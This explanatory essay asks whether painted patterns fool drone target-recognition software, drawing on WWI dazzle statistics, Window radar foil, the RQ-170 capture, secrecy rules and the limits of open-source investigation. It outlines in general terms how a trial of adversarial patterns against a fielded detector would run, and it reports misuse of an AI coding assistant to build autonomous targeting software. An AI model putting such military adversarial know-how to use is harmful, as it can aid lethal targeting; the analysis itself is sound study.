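The Admiralty's 1918 analysis produced these figures, with the size of the ships in the last row:

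| Measure | Dazzle ships | Plain ships |
|---|---|---|
| Sailings on which a submarine attacked | 1.47% | 1.12% |
| Torpedoed ships that sank | 43% | 54% |
| Torpedoed ships hit amidships | 41% | 52% |
| Ships over 5,000 tons | 38% | 13% |

The first row seems to count against dazzle, and the next two seem to support it. If dazzle spoiled a commander's aim, fewer of his torpedoes would hit the middle of the ship, and the ship might be more likely to survive. But all three differences are hard to establish. By the formula above, reliably comparing the attack rates would take about 16,400 sailings of each kind, and each of the other two comparisons would take about 320 torpedoed ships of each kind.

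The difference in size is a more serious problem. If submarines attacked large ships about two and a half times as often as small ones, size alone would explain the whole gap in attack rates. For size to explain the gap in sinkings too, about 16% of large ships and 60% of small ones would have to sink after a hit, assuming that the torpedoed ships had the same mix of sizes. That is a very big difference, so size may account for only part of the gap in sinkings. But a single dividing line at 5,000 tons is crude, and the dazzle ships may also have been larger within each group.

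Speed and route matter as well. A fast liner crossing the Atlantic and a slow coaster carrying coal along the English coast faced different risks however they were painted. The records also omit some of the successes Wilkinson hoped for. If a commander misjudged a ship's course and never got close enough to fire, the British might not have known he was there.

Comparing losses before and after dazzle doesn't show whether it worked. Lovell, Sharman and Meese (2024), in *Dazzle camouflage*, give the number of Allied ships lost or damaged each year: 1,523 in 1916, 3,725 in 1917 and 1,649 in 1918. Losses and damage therefore more than doubled in 1917, the year dazzle was introduced, and more than halved the year after. But submarine activity had roughly tripled between 1916 and 1917, and historians usually credit the later fall to convoys, which Britain introduced in the middle of 1917.

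The committee finished its report on 31 July 1918. Raven quotes the Admiralty as concluding that "no definitive case on material grounds can be made out for any benefit". The Admiralty added that the statistics did not prove dazzle harmful either. It thought the paint might still be worth keeping, on fewer ships, because it was cheap and raised the crews' confidence. This is a reasonable reading of the figures, and dazzle may still have saved a modest number of ships.

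### The American figures

The US Navy was much more confident and considered the value of dazzle "beyond doubt", particularly for large and fast ships. Harold Van Buskirk, who analysed the American records in 1919, counted 78 plain ships and 18 camouflaged ones among the merchant ships of at least 2,500 tons lost between March and November 1918. These counts are weaker evidence than the British data because nobody knows how many plain ships were at sea, although Fast Company calls them a cleaner signal.

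The Americans had painted about 1,256 ships, so 18 losses is a rate of about 1.4%. If 5,400 plain ships had faced the same risks, 78 losses would be about the same rate. With only 1,000 plain ships, the rate would be 7.8%, more than five times as high. Time at sea matters too, since a ship painted in October spent only a few weeks of the war in dazzle.

Writers often repeat that submarines or other causes sank only 1% of the American dazzle ships. That figure appears to leave out some losses. Of the 18 dazzle ships that sank, torpedoes sank 11, or 0.9% of those painted, while collisions sank four and mines three. Leaving out collisions makes sense in a study of torpedo attacks, but they would have to be left out for the 78 plain ships too. Meese and Strong (2025), in *Blodgett's (1919) “Ship camouflage” 105 years on*, also point out that the 1% figure came without a comparison with plain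 ships.

### Blodgett's model ships

An experiment can provide the comparison group that the war did not. Leo Blodgett, a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, ran one for his 1919 thesis. His observers looked through a periscope at model ships on a belt painted to look like the sea, and turned a dial to show where each ship seemed to be heading. He tested 12 dazzle designs against four painted skies and reported errors of up to about 60 degrees, compared with almost none for plain black and grey ships.

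Meese and Strong, at Aston University, reexamined Blodgett's tables more than a century later. They found arithmetic mistakes and excluded 40 of the 288 entries. Blodgett had also averaged the size of the errors and ignored their direction, which made the effect look larger and more consistent than it was. His results for plain ships were the least reliable, because he did not record how many trials he ran or who took part.

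In the corrected data, observers misjudged ships heading partly towards them by 31.4 degrees on average, and ships heading partly away by 18.0 degrees in the opposite direction. Meese and Strong explain this with two effects. A distant ship tends to look as if it is sailing straight across the view, which they call hysteresis, or horizon bias. The paint adds a "twist" that makes the bow seem to point further away from the observer. The two effects add together for an approaching ship and partly cancel for a departing one, so their sizes follow from the two averages:

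- horizon bias = (31.4 + 18.0) / 2 = 24.7 degrees
- twist = (31.4 − 18.0) / 2 = 6.7 degrees

Most of the error Blodgett seemed to have found was therefore not caused by dazzle. To check this, Meese and Strong showed 16 people photographs of Blodgett's models and copies with the dazzle replaced by grey. This is the replay test with people in place of a detector. The horizon bias was 19.4 degrees both with and without dazzle, and the dazzle shifted the apparent heading by only about 3 degrees. The photographs were black and white and taken from slightly above periscope height, which may have weakened the effect.

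Press summaries have confused the two effects. Fast Company attributes the horizon effect to dazzle's intersecting lines, but the effect also appeared on plain grey ships in both Aston's experiment and the one by Lovell and colleagues.

Lovell and colleagues used a computer model of the liner *Mauretania* in plain grey and five patterns, seen from 29 or 30 directions. The twist reached about 10 degrees with a pattern of regular circles. It adds to the horizon bias on approaching ships and reduces it on departing ones, so the same paint can protect a ship on one course and make it easier to aim at on another. Their simulated torpedo attacks suggest that dazzle might have helped only fast ships, and only against submariners with little horizon bias.

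These experiments measure how people judge still pictures, so they don't show how many ships dazzle saved. Submariners could watch a ship move and look up its true length in identification books. But the experiments show how a wartime count could go wrong even with excellent records. If a pattern helps from some angles and hurts from others, its average effect over all encounters may be close to zero. A count of striped trucks could have the same problem if, for example, the paint hides the cab from a detector but makes the side stand out.

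### A trial that would settle it for trucks

Trucks are easier to test than ships in one important way. Nobody can recreate a submarine commander of 1918, but testers can copy a drone's software exactly. A decisive trial would work roughly like this:

1. Use the fielded model, with the same camera, software version, confidence threshold and tracker as in combat.
2. Fly over the same trucks with and without the pattern, using removable printed covers, and draw lots for the order.
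3. Repeat the passes at different distances, angles and times of day, on open and tree-lined roads.
4. Add a second bold pattern that nobody designed to fool software. If it works equally well, the detector is probably reacting to unfamiliar paint in general.
5. Decide beforehand what counts as a miss, such as no lock by 500 metres, and record every frame and score. Operators may stop a flight for safety but may not help the software.

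Covers would change a truck's heat, so a test with a thermal camera would need matched trucks with real paint.

Comparing each truck with itself, painted and unpainted, also reduces the number of flights. The result depends only on the pairs in which the detector finds one version and misses the other. If there are six such pairs and the detector misses the painted version in all six, the probability of a result this one-sided by luck is 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 3%. If the detector misses 30% of unpainted trucks and 45% of painted ones, and the paint never helps it, about 50 pairs would give the usual 80% chance of showing a difference. If the miss rates are the same but the detector finds only the painted version in 8 of every 100 pairs, about 106 pairs would be needed. At 20 passes a day, those 212 passes would take 11 days, short enough to finish before the next software update.

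The side that flies the drones could test a pattern most easily, because it has the model and can copy the enemy's stripes from photographs or paint captured trucks. The side that paints the trucks would need a captured drone with readable software. A red-team programme such as DARPA's SABER could also run the test if the military gave it a fielded system.

The army with the trucks could also test the pattern without the enemy's software, by drawing lots to decide which trucks to paint and then comparing losses. This would remove most of the bias caused by differences between roads and units, and the Admiralty could have done the same with ships in 1917. But if drones destroyed 5% of plain trucks in a month and 4% of painted ones, the army would need about 6,700 trucks of each kind to detect the difference reliably. Even then, it would not know whether painted trucks survived more often because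 the stripes had fooled the software or because they had confused human pilots.

A university could hire the trucks, print the covers and fly the drones, but it would have to get the model from an army or a manufacturer.

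## Why does neither side say what it knows?

An army that ran such a trial would have good reasons to keep the result secret. Publishing it would show the enemy which pattern to paint on its trucks, if the army flew the drones, or which pictures to add to its training data, if the army owned the trucks. Both sides can also gain by claiming successes they did not have, so a public claim or denial is weak evidence of what happened.

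### What each side loses by talking

Enemy drones can see the stripes an army paints on its trucks to fool recognition software, but the army can keep secret that the stripes work. Suppose the drones pass over 100 striped trucks a week, and the stripes hide 15 that the software would otherwise find. If announcing this prompts the enemy to retrain its software four weeks sooner, the drones find about 60 trucks that they would have missed.

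An announcement can also reveal how the army learned about the model. Only somebody who could run the enemy's detector would know that a pattern lowers a truck's score from 0.71 to 0.38. The enemy would probably conclude that its opponent had recovered readable software from a crashed drone, and start encrypting it. An optimised pattern may also contain clues, since Yao and colleagues could sometimes infer traits of the model that an attacker had used.

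If the side flying the drones admits that a pattern fooled its detector, the enemy learns what to paint on every truck. That side has a reason to stay quiet even after fixing the weakness, as Britain did with Oboe, a radio system that guided its bombers to their targets. In January 1944 Germany learned Oboe's secrets from a downed aircraft and began jamming it. The British moved to new wavelengths but kept sending the old signal so that the Germans would go on jamming it. The trick worked for more than six months, according to O'Dell, an RAF officer, in *To What Extent Did Royal Air Force Employment of Electronic Warfare Contribute*. An army that had retrained its detector could likewise say nothing and let the enemy keep using a pattern that no longer worked.

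Relations with suppliers and allies are another reason to stay silent. Ukraine flies the American-made Hornet. If stripes did fool it, a public complaint would embarrass the manufacturer and might put Ukraine's future supply at risk. Other customers might be using the same model, and their enemies would learn of the weakness too.

The side flying the drones is therefore best able to confirm an attack, but it also has the most to lose by doing so. The side with the trucks would like to announce a success but usually can't tell whether its attack worked.

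### What each side gains by talking

A government can raise morale at home by announcing that it has defeated an expensive enemy weapon, and may also hope to deter the enemy from using it. The announcement can serve either purpose even if it is false. Even a useless pattern could help if the enemy took it seriously, because developers would spend time on it and the retrained model might start marking painted civilian vehicles as targets. The side with the drones can bluff too. Kolesnyk, the Ukrainian officer who dismissed the stripes, would have had reason to dismiss them even if they were causing misses.

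Companies have conflicting commercial interests in what the public learns. A drone manufacturer wants buyers to see its hits and not its misses, which a competitor would gladly publicise. A company selling camouflage wants customers to believe that its patterns work. None of them needs to lie to mislead the public. A manufacturer, for example, can choose which videos to post.

Soldiers also publish things that their commanders would prefer to keep quiet. But a photograph of a striped truck mostly shows that someone tried a countermeasure, not whether it worked. A drone operator's screen recording would be more useful if it showed the truck without the box that detection software draws around objects it recognizes.

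Rivalry within a country's forces can also reveal information. After the Second World War, Arthur Harris, the former head of RAF Bomber Command, complained in his memoirs that the authorities had made his crews wait for a weapon that worked.

### Window and Düppel

Britain and Germany faced a similar choice in the 1940s about whether to reveal a method of confusing radar with metal foil, which the British called Window and the Germans called Düppel. This was not adversarial machine learning, because radar at the time contained no trained model.

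A radar sends out radio waves and detects their echoes. A metal strip half as long as the wavelength reflects the waves very strongly for its size. Germany's Würzburg radars, which directed guns, searchlights and fighters, used a wavelength of 53.5 cm, so strips of about 27 cm worked well against them. A bundle weighing a few pounds produced an echo much like a bomber's. Anyone who picked up a strip could measure it and work out which radar it was meant for.

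Churchill, in *The Hinge of Fate*, dates the British proposal to 1937, when his scientific adviser Frederick Lindemann prompted him to put it to a government committee on air defence. Secret trials succeeded early in 1942. Bomber Command wanted to use the foil immediately, but Fighter Command wanted to keep it secret until Britain had a countermeasure. The method was simple enough for Germany to copy, and British fighters would then be unable to find German bombers. Harris's 1947 memoir, partly reproduced in Spartacus Educational's *Metallised Strips*, also mentions a shortage of factories to make the strips and difficulty getting aluminium.

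Churchill called the heads of both commands to a conference on 22 June 1943. They guessed that the Germans had already thought of using foil, but their main argument did not depend on that guess. They argued that Britain would gain more than Germany even if Germany copied it, because the German bomber force was declining while British attacks were growing. Their experts expected foil to cut British bomber losses by more than a third. The conference approved its use once German imitation could no longer harm the operations in Sicily, and gave the highest priority to countermeasures for Britain's own radar.

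British bombers first dropped the strips over Hamburg on the night of 24–25 July 1943. *POINTBLANK and Area Attacks*, from a history of the RAF, records that 12 of 791 bombers were lost, or about 1.5%. In a raid on the same city in similar weather a year earlier, the British had lost 7.2% of their bombers, according to O'Dell. British listeners also heard German controllers panicking over the radio, so they had direct evidence on the first night that the strips were having an effect. An army that paints its trucks to fool a detector gets no comparable evidence when the detector misses one.

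Germany had held back for the same reason. The RAF Museum's *Bundle of Window* explains that they feared giving the RAF a tool against German radar. Churchill learned after the war that Hermann Göring, the head of the German air force, had impounded the papers and forbidden anyone to mention the subject. O'Dell writes that Göring was so horrified by the results of German experiments in 1942 that he banned work on countermeasures, in case the secret leaked.

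The ban may not have been total. *Düppel considerations*, a web page on the history of German radar, summarises a wartime document that lists a call for immediate action against foil in October 1942, an order to begin countermeasures in December and a test report in January 1943. One of the document's earlier dates may be a typing error, but the later entries are hard to reconcile with a total ban. Göring may have relaxed it, or parts of the air ministry may have worked around it. Germany was still unprepared when the bombers set out for Hamburg in July 1943. The document's first listed demonstration of a countermeasure took place 17 days later, on 10 August.

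The British were right to fear that the enemy would adapt. Losses on the next three raids on Hamburg rose to 2.2%, 3.6% and 4.1%, although violent storms probably contributed to the last figure. German controllers stopped trying to guide each fighter to one bomber and instead broadcast the position of the whole formation, which the foil cloud helped to reveal. By early 1944 most German night fighters had a new radar that the foil did not affect. O'Dell puts average British losses over Germany at 6.3% in January 1944. Germany used its own foil from October 1943, but by then had too few bombers to gain much from it.

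The people involved still disagreed about the delay after the war, when they could speak freely. Churchill thought that Britain had released the foil "at about the right time". Harris believed that using it in the first months of 1943 would have saved hundreds of aircraft and thousands of lives. Each was defending a position he had taken during the war. Churchill also wrote that bomber losses never returned to their earlier level. That is hard to reconcile with the figure for January 1944, since the average for 1942 was 4.1%.

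### The American drone in Iran

In December 2011 Iran displayed an American RQ-170, a secret reconnaissance drone, in apparently good condition, and said it had captured the aircraft electronically. The Christian Science Monitor's *Did Iran hijack the 'beast'* reports an anonymous Iranian engineer's claim that his country had overridden the drone's satellite navigation signal with a false one, so that it landed in Iran as if at its home base. The Diplomat's *Did Iran Hack U.S. Drone* (2011) quotes him explaining that the first step was to jam the communications link and force the drone onto autopilot. His account raises the same problem of proof as a claim that paint fooled a detector, although it doesn't involve a trained model.

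The United States at first acknowledged only that it had lost control of a drone over western Afghanistan. Officials blamed a malfunction, according to Defense One's *Iran claims it hijacked RQ-170 by GPS tampering* (2011). In Fox News' *Iran hijacked spy drone with GPS hack ridiculous official says*, an anonymous senior official called Iran's claim to have hijacked the drone "ludicrous". On 12 December the US government asked for the drone back, and Iran refused.

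The public evidence clearly shows that the United States lost an RQ-170 drone and that Iran obtained it, but it doesn't establish why the drone came down.

Outside experts could only judge whether the story was possible. Defense One mentions Western military specialists and published research that made it seem plausible. The Christian Science Monitor interviewed American specialists who were deeply sceptical and counted at least three major technical hurdles. Some engineers objected that the RQ-170 steered mainly by an inertial system, which calculates its position from the aircraft's own movements rather than from satellite signals. In *Iran Hijacked U.S. Drone*, Goldsmith (2011) also doubted the story.

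The aircraft's condition was some evidence of a controlled landing. Dan Goure, an American defence analyst, thought it ruled out an engine or navigation failure, leaving an electronic attack or a fault in the command system as the possible causes. But some US officials said the drone had broken into three pieces and that Iran had reassembled and painted it. In 2013 Iran released video that it said came from the drone's memory. If the video was genuine, it showed that Iran could read some of the stored data, but not that it had steered the aircraft.

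A calculation with invented numbers shows how little the claim and the denial should change an observer's estimate. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 20% chance that the drone was hijacked before either government speaks. The observer also thinks Iran would claim a hijacking 60% of the time if it had carried one out, and 50% of the time if a faulty drone had come down on its territory. Iran's claim then multiplies the odds of a hijacking by 0.6/0.5, raising them from 0.25 (0.2/0.8) to 0.30, which is a probability of 23%.

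Suppose also that the United States would deny a real hijacking 95% of the time and a false claim 99% of the time. Its denial then lowers the probability only from 23% to about 22%. It would admit a real hijacking 5% of the time and a false one 1% of the time, so an admission would multiply the odds by five and raise the probability from 23% to 60%. An admission is much stronger evidence because a government rarely admits to a hijacking that didn't happen.

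### "No comment on the specifics"

Brave1, the Ukrainian defence technology initiative, has been even less specific about Russia's new camouflage. Its spokesman told RFE/RL in 2026 that Russian forces were "continuously testing new camouflage" and that Ukraine was "continuously adapting too", but had "no comment on the specifics". In July a Brave1 spokesman acknowledged to *The Economist*, in an article that Infobae republished, that the Russians were adapting, but said Ukraine was adapting faster.

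The stripes may have caused misses that led developers to retrain the software, but the statement doesn't confirm this. Ukraine's developers retrain their models regularly anyway, and could have added striped trucks after seeing the photographs, even if no detector had failed in the field. "Adapting" could also mean relying more on operators or thermal cameras. The claim to be faster would be more informative if it included the date when a detector missed striped trucks and the later date when it found them.

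Brave1's spokesman was more definite about drone strikes, telling RFE/RL that a human always authorises them. Ukraine has a political reason to give that reassurance, whereas details about a detector's performance would mainly help Russia. Brave1's disclosures fit those incentives, so its silence about the stripes is weak evidence of whether they worked.

Each speaker in the table could have made the same statement whether or not the attack worked.

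| Statement | Why say it if the attack worked? | Why say it if the attack failed or never happened? |
|---|---|---|
| Iran: we guided the drone down | To take credit and deter further flights | To turn a lucky find into a victory |
| US officials: it malfunctioned | To hide a weakness in the drone | Because it is true |
| Kolesnyk: the paint will not stop us | To discourage the enemy from painting more trucks | Because it is true |
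| Brave1: we are adapting | Because developers are fixing the misses | Because developers update the software routinely |

### What the rules keep secret

Official secrecy rules would cover many of the missing details. Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, sets out what US officials may classify. Eligible subjects include weapons systems and the "vulnerabilities or capabilities" of systems that matter to national security. The official must also be able to describe the damage disclosure could be expected to cause. A finding that a detector in service misses 45% of trucks with a particular pattern would easily qualify, although these provisions are not specific to AI.

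The order also lets officials classify a collection of unclassified facts if together they reveal something new. A single drone video of a striped truck might therefore be unclassified, while a table of miss rates from 500 such videos is secret. An investigator would need the table to tell whether the pattern works.

Officials are not allowed to classify information to conceal an error or prevent embarrassment. It is hard for outsiders to check whether they follow this rule, because a failed detector is embarrassing and its details are also useful to an enemy. An official who wants to avoid embarrassment can usually cite a risk to national security.

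Britain's Freedom of Information Act 2000 has a similar effect. It allows public authorities to withhold information whose release would be likely to harm the effectiveness of British forces or of forces working with them, though they must weigh this against the public interest. They can also refuse to confirm or deny that the information exists if confirming it would do the same harm. Someone who asked the Ministry of Defence whether a pattern had ever fooled a British detector could get the same reply whether the answer was yes or no.

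Public test reports leave gaps too. The Pentagon's operational test office publishes a yearly report on major weapons programmes. For the 2021 fiscal year, it also prepared a more detailed edition, which was unclassified but not released to the public. An outsider would need the details recorded in a proper trial to judge how well a pattern works, but an enemy would want the same details when choosing how to paint its trucks. This may be why Schuyler Moore of CENTCOM used the tyres as her example rather than a failure of one of her command's own models.

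### Keeping a secret or not knowing

A side may say nothing because it has something to hide or because it doesn't know that anything is wrong. In the winter of 1943–44, British bombers carried a radar called H2S that mapped the ground below them, and many crews left it on for the whole flight. The Germans picked up its transmissions and used them to track the bombers. O'Dell describes the RAF as unaware of this at the time. A neutral observer would have heard nothing from either side, because Germany was keeping the tracking secret and Britain did not know that it had a problem.

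An army whose detector misses painted trucks could easily be in the RAF's position. Operators may assume the road was empty, and a developer who sees accuracy fall may blame the weather. Secrecy can make this worse. If reports of missed trucks are classified and never reach the developer, the army has the evidence but nobody in it knows that the painted pattern works.

Outsiders can sometimes tell the difference from what an army does. A spy who learned of Britain's urgent work to protect its own radar in the summer of 1943 could have correctly concluded that its leaders took foil seriously. A sudden order for thermal cameras, or a request to developers for thousands of pictures of striped trucks, would suggest that an army was worried about the paint. It would not prove that a detector had already failed, since a cautious army would prepare after seeing the first photograph.

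Time can also distinguish the two explanations. Harris published his account of the foil dispute four years after the Hamburg raids, and by 1950 Churchill had told newspaper readers that Germany had kept the same secret. Those accounts were possible because people had recognised what the foil did and remembered or recorded it. If a drone crew never noticed the truck and nobody saved the frames, there will be no record of the miss to declassify.

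## What can outside investigators see?

Open-source investigators can study the war in Ukraine without either army's classified records, because soldiers, drone units and bloggers post huge numbers of videos and photographs, and companies sell satellite images of the roads and airfields. Investigators use this material to work out where a truck burned, which drone a piece of wreckage came from and how many bombers a raid destroyed. They learn much less about software, because a detector's scores normally stay inside the drone.

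### From a posted clip to a place on the map

An investigator who finds a clip of a burning truck usually starts by searching for earlier copies, since people often repost old footage as new. The investigator then geolocates the clip by matching the bends in the road, the power lines and the buildings to satellite images until only one place fits. Shadows give a rough time of day.

Open-source findings can be precise about an event's location but uncertain about its cause. One post collected in *A dataset of Open Source Intelligence (OSINT) Tweets about the Russo-Ukrainian war* (2024) gives the coordinates of an explosion at Dovhenke to six decimal places, but says the source was "probably" an ammonium nitrate tank rather than chlorine gas.

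Other investigators keep lists of destroyed equipment. The website Oryx (2022) tries to remove duplicates and leaves out any item whose origin it can't establish. These rules make each entry more reliable, but the list still misses losses that nobody photographed. A typical loss tally gives the type of vehicle and its fate, such as one KAMAZ truck, destroyed, but not how the vehicle was painted or what software any drone involved was running.

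Satellite images work best for large things that stay still. After Ukraine's drone raid on Russian air bases in June 2025, high-resolution images of one base showed scorched grass but no obvious damage to the aircraft. The Moscow Times' *We Analyzed New Drone Footage of Ukraine's Operation Spider's Web* (2025) matches the burnt patches to smoke in Ukrainian video. Some drones therefore probably exploded beside the bombers, but burnt grass doesn't show whether a pilot misjudged the dive, a radio link failed or software locked on to the wrong thing.

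A moving truck is much harder to photograph by satellite. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), which monitored an arms embargo, found that smugglers stopped unloading ships during the 90 minutes of daytime commercial satellite coverage each day. The sharpest commercial images have pixels about 30 cm wide, so even if a satellite passes at the right moment, a truck 2.5 metres wide is about eight pixels across and a half-metre stripe is less than two.

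| Method | What it can help establish | What it usually leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs of a vehicle | That somebody used a pattern, and perhaps why | Whether any model saw it |
| Strike video | That a drone met the vehicle, and sometimes that targeting software was on | The score, and the vehicles that the software missed |
| Satellite images | The place and result of an attack on a fixed target | The software, and most moving vehicles |
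| Wreckage | That this type of drone could run a model | The model's output on that flight |

None of these methods can establish the fourth fact, that the pattern caused the error, because none includes a replay test.

### What strike videos leave out

Some strike videos come close to showing a detector's output. *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* (Modern Ghana, 2026) describes a clip posted by Ukraine's Azov unit on 16 April 2026, in which a red square marks a Russian truck as a Hornet drone's potential target. *American Hornet* (Shumlianskyi, 2026) reports that the drone's operator also sees prompts naming the type of each detected target.

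If an unedited recording showed those prompts correctly labelling a striped truck, it would show that the paint had failed on that pass. A plain red square is weaker evidence, because a tracker can draw one around a truck that the operator picked by hand. A truck with no square would also be ambiguous, since an editor may have removed the overlay.

The larger problem is that the side that hit the truck chooses what to publish. The Kyiv Independent's *How Ukraine's new middle strike drone campaign aims to strangle Russian logistics* (2026) counts more than fifty strikes in Azov's footage alone. The monitoring group Tochnyi geolocated 55 strikes on Russian logistics vehicles in April 2026 and 130 in May, up from one in January, according to Shevko's *Ukrainian drones threaten Russian supply routes across occupied territories* (2026). These counts are good evidence that the campaign grew. But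 there is no matching count of trucks that drones passed without attacking, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from them.

Other published numbers don't fill the gap:

- Ukraine's General Staff claimed 483 Russian vehicles on 29 May alone, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s “Logistics Lockdown” sets all-time daily record since full-scale war began* (2026). That is far more than Tochnyi's total for the month, but the official figure isn't limited to supply vehicles or to strikes that outsiders could locate.
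- A defence source told Janes that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornets in three months, as Rozouvan (2026), in *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*, reports. That is about 3,300 a month, and 130 is 4% of 3,300. But this isn't a hit rate. It compares strikes in May by several kinds of drone with summer launches of one kind, and many strikes never appear online.
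- An analyst cited by Events in Ukraine estimated that drones hit at most 1–5% of the vehicles on key roads. Most of the others may never have met a drone, so this says little about how often drones miss.

A hypothetical example shows how selective posting of strike videos hides the effect of paint. Suppose drones pass 200 plain trucks and 200 striped ones, and their detectors find 70% of the plain trucks (140) and 55% of the striped ones (110). If the drones hit 80% of the trucks they find, and the operators post half of the hits, the public sees 56 videos of plain trucks and 44 of striped ones. If the paint had no effect but only 157 striped trucks had passed, the public would see the same number of videos. An outsider who doesn't know how many striped trucks passed can't tell these two cases apart.

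The side under attack also films, but its videos often show hits. Censor.NET's *Ruscist films failed attempts to shoot down Hornet drones* describes a video in which a Russian soldier records two Hornets striking a van while troops fire at them. Some failures become public. Shumlianskyi's article includes a photograph of the wreckage of a Hornet that had attacked a truck unsuccessfully, and mentions reports of misses in which the automatic lock failed to allow for small obstacles. In those cases, the drone had already found a target. If a Hornet never notices a truck, nobody has a reason to film, so the public record has the least evidence of the error that striped paint would cause.

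### How researchers have measured the bias

Both sides published selected drone footage during the 2020 war between Armenia and Azerbaijan. Writing about that war before the 2022 invasion of Ukraine, Michael Kofman and Leonid Nersisyan warned that a social media feed full of such clips could make drones seem dominant even though armour and artillery were still causing many of the casualties. The Center for Public Integrity's *How drones in Ukraine help fuel propaganda and shape perception* quotes them and notes that the United States and Israel have also released drone footage selectively.

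Official counting of drone hits may strengthen the bias. Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, described a monthly total of 33,019 Russian soldiers hit by drones as verified, with drone footage among the accepted evidence, according to Forces News. A unit that needs video to get credit for a hit has more reason to save that video than footage of an apparently empty road.

Estimates of losses can differ widely even when the targets are large and stationary. After the June 2025 air base raid, Ukraine's government claimed more than 40 destroyed aircraft, while two US officials estimated around 10. WEIS Radio's *Aftermath of Ukraine drone strike on Russian airfields shown in satellite imagery* adds that Janes, using open sources, counted five destroyed at one of the bases. Outsiders could narrow this disagreement because the bombers' positions were known and the wrecks stayed in place.

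Statistics can correct for some bias when several sources describe the same losses. *Estimating conflict losses and reporting biases* uses a model and 4,609 reports of military and civilian losses in Ukraine to estimate the losses and the sources' biases together. It finds that both sides probably overestimate the enemy's personnel losses, and that Russian sources understate their own. The method needs reports to compare, so it can't correct for a miss that neither side noticed.

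Reporting delays can also mislead investigators. In *Forecasting Russian Equipment Losses Using Time Series and Deep Learning Models*, Teagan (2025) used visually confirmed losses from the website WarSpotting. He left out June 2025 because that month's reports were incomplete, and attributed delays partly to safety concerns, poor internet connections and the time needed for verification. He also found lulls at weekends and surges of uploads on Mondays, and suggested that reporting habits shaped the recent figures more than the fighting did. That conclusion rests partly on how smooth one model's forecasts were, which is weak support, but the delays are a practical problem. If videos of burning striped trucks became rarer for two weeks, the paint might be working or the uploads might be late.

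### What captured drones have revealed

Wreckage is the best evidence outsiders have that a type of drone can run a model. Frontliner found no real confirmation of Russia's AI claims for the Lancet in 2023 beyond promotional videos and Russian media reports. The evidence for later drones is better. Frontliner dates the first confirmed combat use of a Shahed attack drone with a camera and an AI module to 19 June 2025, and reports that Ukraine intercepted a V2U near Pokrovsk in October 2025.

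Ukrainian specialists who examined intercepted V2U drones found no communication parts for operator control, but they did find a computer powerful enough to run AI recognition software. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* concludes from this and the drones' observed behaviour that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous system. The missing radio is strong evidence, since nobody can approve a target in flight without a link. But investigators can't tell from the computer's power which objects the model recognises or how low a confidence score it accepts.

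CSIS also reports that V2Us use visual markings to coordinate as a group. Some of the bold paint on Russian drones, which *The Economist* presumed was there to confuse Ukrainian interceptors, might therefore help other Russian drones recognise them. However, there is no public evidence that the painted drones were V2Us.

Russian analysts have studied the Hornet in a similar way. Shumlianskyi, who drew on their published work, lists two daytime cameras, a range of 300–500 metres for locking on to a target, and details of the battery and radio. The analysts could measure or identify much of this from the parts. It is harder to establish what the software does. Some Hornets switched targets and attacked infantry, which Shumlianskyi takes as a hint that air-defence teams are on the drone's list of priority targets. But the drones would have behaved the same way if an operator had decided to attack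 the soldiers.

Russia captured and dismantled a Hornet drone but did not get the software that makes it work, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia captures Hornet AI drone that Ukraine uses to cut logistics*, which relays a report by Defense Express. These two Ukrainian outlets would have difficulty finding out what Russian engineers copied from the drone's memory, and Russia would have reason to hide a success. The claim is plausible, but Russia may still have a copy of the drone's AI model.

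The surviving wreckage is also a biased sample. The Lowdown Blog (2026) relays a claim that the Hornet's fuses are nearly 100% reliable, which leaves very few drones to examine. Shumlianskyi, however, writes that the Russians have collected a large number of remains. Both can be true if fragments are common and intact computers are rare. The Hornet also has a programmable self-destruct mode, so an intact computer probably comes from a flight on which something unusual happened. Because the makers change the design quickly, a drone that crashed in March may differ from one that passed a striped truck in June.

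None of these accounts mentions anyone publishing a detector recovered from a drone. Ukrainian investigators reportedly found readable recognition software in one Russian wreck, as Katola described, but the public did not get a copy. With a published model, a university could run its own trial of painted trucks, although the result would apply only to that version.

Outsiders can also learn about drone software without a crashed drone. DroneXL reports that Anthropic, an American AI company, says a freelance Russian team used its coding assistant to build software for drone swarms that pick their own targets. Anthropic saw evidence of the work directly, but outsiders have only its description, which is not enough to test whether a pattern fools the software.

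### Why outsiders can map jamming

Attacks on satellite navigation are much easier to observe, because aircraft and ships broadcast their positions. According to the UN Panel of Experts on Libya, an aircraft using a system called ADS-B determines its position from satellites and transmits it automatically. Ships have a similar system called AIS. Anyone with a suitable receiver can pick up the signals, and several websites collect them.

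Jamming drowns out the satellite signal, so aircraft in the affected area report less accurate positions or stop reporting them. Spoofing replaces the signal with a false one. A ship may then seem to be parked at an airport, or an aircraft may appear to jump 150 km in ten seconds, which would require a speed of 54,000 km/h. An analyst can map where and when this happens without seeing the jammer or any military record. If 30 aircraft lose their positions over the same stretch of coast at the same time, separate equipment faults are a very unlikely explanation. When a recognition system misses a single truck, the analyst has no similar pattern to help tell an attack from an ordinary error.

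The UN Panel's investigation of the cargo ship *Ana* shows how much outsiders can learn from broadcasts, although the case involved a false identity rather than a false satellite signal. On 18 March 2020 the ship switched off its AIS transmitter at a berth in Istanbul. Nine minutes later, a signal from the same berth gave the name *Pray*, the same ship length as the *Ana*, and a registration number that no ship had ever held. The Panel also had a photograph, taken two days earlier, of the *Ana* with the name *Pray* on its hull.

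Investigators can also learn from a gap in transmissions. Another ship, the *Bana*, stopped transmitting for just over three days on a stretch that should have taken less than 13 hours, so the Panel could calculate that more than two and a half days were unaccounted for. A military detector never broadcasts its scores, so investigators can't learn anything from their absence.

This method depends on civilian traffic, and military drones don't normally announce their positions. The Panel also reported, citing a confidential source, that a Turkish system had jammed the drones of Khalifa Haftar, the commander of one side in Libya's civil war.

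### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The same UN report started a dispute about whether a drone had attacked people on its own. The Kargu-2, a small quadcopter made by the Turkish company STM, can dive into a target under manual control or steer itself using machine vision. In one paragraph of a 548-page document, the Panel wrote that drones or "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had "hunted down and remotely engaged" Haftar's retreating forces and their supply convoys in 2020. It added that the autonomous systems were programmed to attack without a data link to the operator.

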